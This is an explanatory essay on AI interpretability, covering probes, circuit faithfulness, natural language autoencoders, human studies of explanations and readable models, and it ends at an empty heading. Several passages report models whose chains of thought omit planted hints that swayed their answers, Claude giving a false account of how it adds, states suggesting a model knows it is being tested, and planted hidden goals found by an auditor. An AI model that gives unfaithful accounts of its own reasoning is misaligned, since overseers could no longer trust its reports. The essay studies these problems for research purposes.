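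The paper tries this on probes. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's internal activity. On BERT, an older language model, probes for positive and negative reviews did better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

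The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe that can identify the word can often give the right answer, and random layers preserve enough of the words' identity for that. A probe's improvement over guessing measures what it can read at a layer, and its improvement over random copies measures how much of that came from training.

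It also matters which parts of the copy are random. In a third experiment, probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activity on their names. The copies kept the trained codes for words, and only the later layers were random. The codes alone gave a score of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average position. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. So the trained later layers add some geographic information, but much of it is already in the word codes. Copies with random codes would have tested whether training had taught the model any geography at all.

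*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of test a low bar. Training can put information into a network that the network doesn't use in its answers, and a probe for that information may still do better on the trained network than on every random copy. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information.

### Switching off everything outside a circuit

Take the sentence "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to". A good language model continues with "Anna". One can measure how firmly it prefers her by subtracting its score for "Tom" from its score for "Anna". Suppose that this margin is 4.0 in the full model, and that somebody proposes a circuit that is meant to explain it. The researcher switches off everything outside the circuit and finds that the margin is now 3.5. With the circuit switched off as well, it is 0. The usual score for the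 circuit's faithfulness is

(circuit − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline) = (3.5 − 0) ÷ (4.0 − 0) = 87.5%

The well-known paper *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for sentences of this type in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit used 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word's position to another. Some heads detected that a name occurred twice, others steered the model away from that name, and others copied the remaining name into the answer. The circuit kept about 87% of the full model's margin.

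"Switching off" a part can mean several things, since a network has to receive some number from it. The researcher can put in zero, or the part's average activity over many sentences. Suppose that the circuit contributes 3.5 in favour of whichever name is right, while the rest of the network adds 0.5 in favour of "Anna" in every sentence, right or wrong. If Anna is the right answer in half of the sentences, the circuit's contributions average out to zero, but the constant 0.5 remains:

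| Replacement value | Full model | Only the circuit intact | Everything replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Average activity | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 100% |

The circuit and the network are the same in both rows. Replacing the outputs of the rest of the network with zeros tests whether the circuit can produce the whole preference by itself. Replacing them with averages keeps whatever is constant across sentences, so it tests only whether the circuit accounts for what changes from one sentence to another. Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences, so their circuit didn't have to account for how the model predicts that a name should come next. That is a reasonable way to narrow the question, but a reader who sees only "87%" may think the circuit does more than it does. Zeros can also mislead, because later parts of the network may never have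 received a zero from that source in training, and their output may then go wrong for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose the full model's margin is 4 for each of two sentences, and the circuit gives 2 for one and 6 for the other. The average margins are equal, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is off by half on both sentences. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the error for each sentence before they average. A score may also exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

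An explanation with a perfect score can still be false if the network can do the same job in two ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses a minimal network in which two units each copy the input, and the output is "on" if either unit is on. Either unit alone produces the correct output, so both one-unit circuits score 100%.

A different intervention, switching off one unit at a time in the intact network, shows that both one-unit explanations are false. If the output depended on one unit alone, switching off that unit would change it. The output doesn't change whichever unit is switched off, so the right explanation is that either unit is enough. In large networks, too, other parts often make up for one that researchers have removed, so a part may play a role in the intact network even though removing it has no visible effect.

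Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate what such experiments can establish. A probe that predicts refusals shows that the activity at some layer contains information about them. If researchers change that activity and the model starts to refuse, they have shown that the change causes refusals on the prompts they tried. They haven't shown that it is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against a new trick for getting around refusals.

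### What a language model writes about its own working

A language model can also explain its own answers in plain English. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths in the model. One estimates the sum, and the other determines from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

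The model presumably learned that description from the many texts in which people explain addition, but it learned to add by whatever method produced correct sums. Training did not require the description to match the method. The researchers' own account is also open to doubt. As Šekrst and Geld point out about the Dallas case from the same research, the researchers traced the steps in a substitute model that they had trained to imitate the original in a more readable form. They checked the result by intervening on the original, so the check was partly independent of the substitute.

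People also give false explanations of their own choices. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of the choice.

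Researchers can create such a record for a language model by introducing a cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

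This is good evidence that a chain of thought may leave out something decisive. It doesn't show how often that happens without planted hints, or whether the reasons the models did give were false. Šekrst and Geld mention a different test, in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it can't have depended on the altered steps.

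### Explanations that help to predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that tests like these look only for failures. Better models are less easily swayed by planted hints and make fewer reasoning errors, so such tests find fewer failures even if the explanations are no more faithful. The paper instead measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

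It uses 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and seven sets of data. Most of these consist of real records, for instance of patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their company, and one consists of moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. A model receives one case, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. Another language model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, and has to predict the first model's answer to a second case that differs in at most two features. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is

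(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Their explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusions were the same for chains of thought as for explanations written for users. Very small models did worst, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

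In about 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Each model answered each case only once, so a few such reversals may be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

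In the task of predicting people's incomes, changes in education made misleading explanations about 1.4 times as common, while changes in sex or race made them no more common. These results don't suggest that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics. The paper concludes that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most.

The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. The paper takes this as a sign that models have some access to their own workings. That is possible, but a simpler possibility is that the same learned associations shape both a model's answers and its explanations. For example, a model that strongly associates chest pain with heart disease will tend both to rely on chest pain and to mention it. Its explanation would then fit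 its behaviour better than another model's would, even if it worked out the explanation entirely from the text in front of it.

### Whether a false account can predict well

An explanation can improve predictions without giving the model's reasons. Suppose a model predicts people's incomes from their occupations, but its explanation cites their education. Because people with more education tend to have better-paid occupations, a predictor who believes the explanation will often be right. The predictor will go wrong when a person's occupation changes but their education doesn't. The second cases in the study are real records, so they include some such changes, but only those that occur in the data. An explanation that shows only that the decision was close would also improve predictions, because a small change is more likely to reverse a close decision.

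The addition case is harder because testing more sums wouldn't help. Anyone who believes that Claude carries the one will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose that the rough path puts 36 + 59 at about 92, and that researchers replace the activity for the final digits, 6 and 9, with the activity for 6 and 0. If Claude uses the school method, there is now nothing to carry, so it should answer 86. If the two paths are separate, it should answer 96, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 6.

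So the value of prediction as evidence depends on what the explanation claims. "Your age made the difference" is a claim about what the model would do with a different age, and well-chosen second cases test it directly. If predictions fail on those cases, the explanation is wrong. "I added the units and carried the one" is a claim about steps, and predictions can't settle it, just as they couldn't distinguish the lender's formula from a table of its decisions. The explanation about carrying is false, but it would do well by the standard of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The study is good evidence that models' explanations often contain true information about which inputs matter, but it doesn't show how the models use those inputs.

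### Turning internal activity into sentences

An explanation of a model's internal steps must be drawn from the network's internal activity or checked against it. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, are meant to describe that activity in ordinary English. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, receives the activity of a single layer and writes a short description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activity captured about 60–80% of the variation in the original.

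Šekrst and Geld argue that this success shows less than it seems to. They imagine a description which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to find the right state. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Reconstruction tests whether a description *identifies* the right state, but not whether it correctly *explains* what that state does.

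The score does seem to favour true statements on average. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one did. But removing a false claim did more damage if it was related to the text than if it was unrelated, which suggests that the score favours claims close to the subject, and favours true claims only because they tend to be close. Invented details did not become rarer as training went on. All the claims in this experiment were about the text that the model had read, and nobody has done the same for claims about what a state does.

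There is some evidence that the explanatory parts can be right. One description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, calculated how this changed the rebuilt activity, and made the same change in the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This intervention showed that the state affects the choice of rhyme. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the reconstruction score did not show this, because it would have been just as high for any other wording that led to the same activity.

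They have a similar worry about descriptions which suggest that a model knows it is being tested. As expected, these descriptions became more common when researchers made the prompts less realistic, and less common when they made them more realistic. Some internal state must therefore respond to the difference. It could represent a belief about being tested, but it could equally represent an artificial style or a format typical of tests, because any of these would respond to the same changes.

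Descriptions like these can be useful before anyone has settled whether they are faithful. In one exercise, an automated auditor with access to them found out why a model misbehaved without seeing the data that had caused the misbehavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but note that confirmation is hardest where it matters most. Researchers who have planted a hidden goal in a model can compare the description with what they planted, but they have no such record when they suspect a hidden goal in a publicly released model.

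They propose that developers report the two parts of each description separately and mark the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention. The reconstructor makes this intervention easier. A researcher can rewrite the claim about softening bad news, see how the rebuilt activity changes, and apply that change to the model. If the rebuilt activity stays the same, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If it changes, the researcher can check whether the model now delivers bad news more bluntly.

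## Experiments on whether explanations help people

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers give them a task, show the explanation to some of them, and compare the results. How much the researchers learn depends on the task.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In the first, real users do a real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, or students use a system that gives homework hints and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend measuring how much human-written explanations help with the same task. A good result at this level is direct evidence that the explanation helps these users with this task, but it may not hold for other users or tasks. The experiments are also expensive, because experts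 have little time to spare.

At the second level, people do a simplified task, and they need not be experts. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. These experiments can show whether people understand an explanation. The results apply to real work only if the simplified task keeps whatever makes the real one difficult.

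The third level tests no people. Researchers measure a property of the explanation or model, such as the number of rules in a list, and treat it as a sign of quality. Faithfulness scores belong here when researchers offer them as evidence that an explanation will help. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

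The credibility of the cheaper levels therefore depends on the more expensive ones. Later experiments tested whether good results at one level predict good results at the next, and found that they often do not.

### A visible model and its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

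The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model was a linear formula that used either two facts about an apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and its weights, while others saw only its predictions. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. On the ordinary apartments, both formulas gave the same rounded predictions, so the four groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

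For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who saw the formula of a model that used two facts about each apartment were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-fact model with its formula hidden, although most people would have done better by following it. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not.

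A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. This time, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

The researchers suspected that the formula's details had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-fact model, warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the formula again did worse than those who couldn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

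In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction just before they gave their own estimate, and those who could read the formula may have stayed too close to an accurate but very high guess. The fourth experiment also counts against this possible cause, because the effect still appeared when nobody had to guess the model's prediction.

In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, even worse than those who saw no weights, which is another sign of overload. The researchers had not predicted this result, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

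A readable model can still help people find faults. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. They inspected the model in advance and had time to think of odd cases, whereas the participants priced one apartment after another. The participants were also members of the public working with a single kind of model, so estate agents or doctors might behave differently.

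### Ratings and simplified tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with the real one. People looked at photographs of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was correct on 18 of the 24 plates, explained its answers either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

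In the simplified task, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the real task, 65 other people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and made the decision themselves:

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people in the simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people in the real task | 37% | 63% |
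| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Users of the real system preferred the ingredient lists but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less safe version. In the simplified task, accuracy did not differ between versions. Preferences in that task happened to favour the safer version, but they did not predict what people would prefer in real use.

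Overall accuracy in the real task also hides the problem, because the AI was usually right:

similar plates: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%

ingredient lists: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

Explanations improved accuracy on average. People got 46% of the plates right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% when it also gave explanations. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have got 75% right.

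Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because predicting the AI's answer takes more effort. People who have to predict it must study the explanations, while people making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the answer. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the simplified task. Eleven people are too few to confirm the effort explanation. The groups in the main experiment were also small, although the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Since the AI was simulated, the study can show how people use explanations but not whether real ones are faithful.

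### Explanations that make people agree with the AI

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. If an explanation makes people follow the AI in an extra share *d* of cases, regardless of whether it is right, then

change in accuracy = *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = (2*p* − 1) × *d*

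When an AI is right 87% of the time and people agree with it 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, even though the explanation has not helped them tell good advice from bad.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations where the AI was much better than people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. The help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

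Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either phrases an expert had picked out or a heat map made with LIME. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

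On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a heat map for that answer. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, which offset the benefit when it was right. On book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

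An expert wrote the arguments for the logic questions to be persuasive, preparing one for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Participants saw the argument for the answer the AI recommended. None of these arguments came from the model, so they could not have shown how it had gone wrong. The heat maps for beer reviews had a similar effect even though they came from the model, so the problem is not limited to explanations written by a person.

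Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out which of their doubts were justified.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

An engineer may want an explanation to help find a spurious correlation, which is a pattern in the training data that a model should not rely on, such as the hospital markers in the chest X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then used several measures to test whether explanations would reveal the fault to someone who did not know what it was.

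Researchers tested whether three kinds of explanation help users detect a model's reliance on a planted signal: feature attributions, explanations based on concepts that people can name, and rankings of the training examples that mattered most for an output. None of the three was effective when the user did not know about the signal, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that did not rely on any planted signal.

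These results limit the use of explanations for finding unsuspected faults, where they would be most valuable. An engineer who already suspects the blurred background can sharpen it and run the model again, without needing a heat map. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers another way to compare methods on the same problem and argues that some of them may detect unknown faults. But even if explanations of a faulty model differ measurably from those of a sound one, an engineer with only the faulty model would still have to notice that something was wrong. Testing whether engineers do would require an experiment at Doshi-Velez and Kim's first level.

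### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures each effect in standard deviations, which express how much scores usually vary, to make different tasks comparable.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither giving participants an explanation nor showing them the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone, and when the AI was better, it scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro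 and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

The finding about explanations is an average, so it could hide benefits in some settings and harm in others, such as the harm in Bansal and colleagues' experiment when the AI was wrong. The analysis also puts every kind of explanation into one category. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

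The next meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for experiments and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Unlike in their earlier meta-analysis, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues report this link only for that comparison.

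The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

Even if the explanations caused the improvement, they may not have done so by helping people understand the AI. When a chatbot suggests a diagnosis and gives reasons, the reasons are also information about the patient. A doctor could learn from them even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, just as a pupil could learn to add from Claude's false account of carrying the one. The 2026 result is a good reason not to assume that language models' written explanations are as ineffective as many heat maps have been. To find out whether written explanations help people judge the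 AI, researchers would need to vary the explanation while keeping the answer and the facts about the case the same.

### Comparing people with the best possible decision

If an explanation makes no difference in an experiment, it may be a bad explanation, people may be using it badly, or the task may have left little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. Researchers first state the decision exactly: the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, and the points for each outcome. They then calculate

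best score = average over all cases of the highest expected score of any action, given the available information

This is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurs in each kind of case. No person with the same information can score higher on average.

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. She scores 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that does not, and, in their calculations, half a point for leaving a patient alone. Take 100 invented patients with chest scans, 40 of whom have the disease:

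| Patients | Model's prediction | What the model relied on | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Disease | A shadow on the lung | 27 |
| 20 | Disease | A marker at the edge of the image | 4 |
| 50 | No disease | No sign of either | 9 |

A biopsy is worth doing only if the chance of disease is above one half. Someone who knew nothing about individual patients would therefore biopsy no one and score 100 × 0.5 = 50. Doctors who followed the model would biopsy 50 patients, find 31 cases and score 31 + 50 × 0.5 = 56. The ideal decision-maker, who can see from the scans that the second group has no shadow, would biopsy only the first group and score 27 + 70 × 0.5 = 62.

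Adding a heat map that shows which part of the scan the model relied on leaves the ideal decision-maker's score at 62. Guo and colleagues prove that any explanation calculated from the input and the prediction leaves the score unchanged if the decision-maker already has both, because it only reprocesses information she has. But the ideal decision-maker also knows how every kind of case turns out, and real people often don't. For example, a refused loan applicant knows her own figures and the lender's answer, but if she doesn't know the formula, she can learn something new from a counterfactual.

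Real doctors may overlook what a scan shows, so the heat map can help them. If they would otherwise follow the model, the heat map can add at most 62 − 56 = 6 points. Suppose an experiment finds that doctors with the heat map don't biopsy 10 of the 20 patients in the second group, and 2 of those 10 have the disease. The doctors then do 40 biopsies, find 29 cases and score 29 + 60 × 0.5 = 59. The heat map has added 3 points, half the maximum.

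Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends making these comparisons in order. Researchers should first check that information about individual cases can improve decisions substantially (here by 62 − 50 = 12 points). Next, they should collect people's decisions without the explanation and check how much room for improvement those decisions leave (here 6 points). Testing the explanation on people is worthwhile only after these two checks.

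Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments. For Bansal and colleagues' reviews, they found that most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements lacked. This is consistent with the explanations' small effect on accuracy, which changed by only −2 to +1 percentage points. People are poor at recognising fake hotel reviews, so explanations had more room to help there. Heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Most of the benefit therefore seems not to have depended on which words the heat map highlighted. One likely reason is that highlighting of any kind made people follow an accurate AI more often.

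They also tried the method on sparse autoencoders. The task was to judge from a text and a few labelled features whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the information that an ideal decision-maker could use. Yet showing three features raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and showing five raised it by 4. A language model made the judgements in place of people, so this trial of the method cannot show how well people would do.

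### Whether usefulness alone makes an explanation good

An explanation can make people feel helped, make the model easier to predict or improve people's decisions, and it can do one of these without doing the others. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw an expert's highlights rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The two-fact price formula was easier to predict, but it did not lead people to better estimates. Sometimes a person needs to be able to predict a model, for instance if she has to apply a decision rule in the field without a computer, but this ability does not guarantee that she will notice when the rule is wrong.

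People's ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation is useful, because people often welcome persuasive explanations that lead them to accept wrong answers. An argument that persuades a student to accept a wrong answer has made her worse at the task, however helpful she found it. A critic could cite such cases against the view that a good explanation is simply a useful one. But if usefulness is measured by what people achieve, these explanations are not useful, so the objection seems to fail.

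Measuring outcomes requires someone to decide which outcomes count. A reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI adviser that tells a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. By the adviser's measure, the explanation made her decision worse, but she may have acted on values that the measure leaves out. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should allow for cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly.

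Usefulness alone also cannot distinguish an explanation from other kinds of help. The heat maps of punctuation marks were an imagined example of this. The random highlights on hotel reviews are a real one, and so is the warning about unusual apartments, which improved people's estimates but explained nothing about the model. A good explanation must also be accurate about what it is meant to explain.

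Accuracy also matters in practice, because a benefit that comes only from users agreeing with the AI more often depends on the AI staying reliable. If the AI in the formula for agreement were right only 40% of the time, 10 points more agreement would lower accuracy by 2 points, and random highlights would give users no sign that the AI had become less reliable. A faithful explanation might contain such a sign, although Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that users could easily miss it if they did not know what to look for.

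## Comparing models built to be readable with explanations added afterwards

If people can read a model directly, nobody has to ask whether a separate explanation matches it. Rudin argues that developers should therefore build readable models wherever mistakes can do serious harm. One of her reasons is that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. Her other reason is empirical. She says simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something meaningful, such as age or debt, so a developer who picks an opaque model gives up readability and gains little accuracy.

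Many researchers assume that models that are easier to explain predict less accurately. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA published a chart showing the methods that are easiest to explain as the least accurate. Rudin points out that the chart's axes have no numbers and that it isn't based on data.

### A short rule list and a secret score

The best-known evidence for Rudin's claim concerns COMPAS, the proprietary score that American courts use. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, a method that Rudin helped to develop. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

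share of wrong predictions + *λ* × number of rules

Here *λ* is the price of a rule. The researchers set it at 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm proves that whole groups of lists cannot win and skips them. In most runs it produced this list or an equivalent one:

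1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested each list on the part left out of its training. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between the ten parts. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

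The comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS. The researchers trained the lists on the same county's records, while experts designed COMPAS from surveys for use in many courts. The researchers also reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to yes or no, counting 5 and above as yes. Even so, the result makes it hard to see what Broward County gained from a secret score that needs more than 130 pieces of information.

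Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge who can read the rules can see what they leave out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. The lists help to explain how this can happen without any rule about race, because they use age and criminal record, and the black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). This doesn't show that the rules are fair, but it lets critics argue about specific questions, such as whether a court should count earlier offences so heavily.

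Rudin notes, however, that judging by its documentation, people could probably read COMPAS if its owner published it. The case therefore does not compare a simple model with an incomprehensible one. The public can inspect a readable model's computation only if the owner discloses the model.

### How often readable models keep up

Rudin describes two other cases, both from her own work. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of who would default and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well on the contest's data, and one that her team had entered anyway won a prize. The other case was a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team made larger gains by reading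 the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Researchers usually compare models on fixed data, so their comparisons miss this benefit.

A wider sample is better evidence than two of Rudin's own projects. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tried both types of model on the same data, with 430 data sets in total. A generalised additive model has the form

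prediction = *g₁(x₁)* + *g₂(x₂)* + … + *gₖ(xₖ)*

where each *g* is a curve fitted to one input. The lender that squares the debt uses a model of this kind, with a straight line for income and a curve for debt. Two graphs show the whole model. From the second, the refused applicant could see the whole curve for debt, not only the part near his own figures.

Neither type of model was consistently better on the three most common measures. Networks tended to do better on larger data sets and on those with more inputs, although their advantage has narrowed over time. When a paper reported several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues used the best one. This probably favours the networks, because they have more settings to adjust.

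But the networks in such studies are not the strongest opaque models for tables. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) cites large comparisons in which ensembles of decision trees do best. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and a boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. On small and medium-sized tables, a pre-trained network called TabPFN now has the best results. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes boosted trees as generally better than neural networks on tables, and additive models as competitive with networks, particularly when data are scarce.

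Rudin's claim has good support against ordinary networks on smaller tables, but a readable model that matches those networks may still be less accurate than boosted trees or TabPFN. A bank can train both kinds of model on its own records and measure how much accuracy the readable one loses, without settling the general question.

### A pattern that accuracy tests could not reveal

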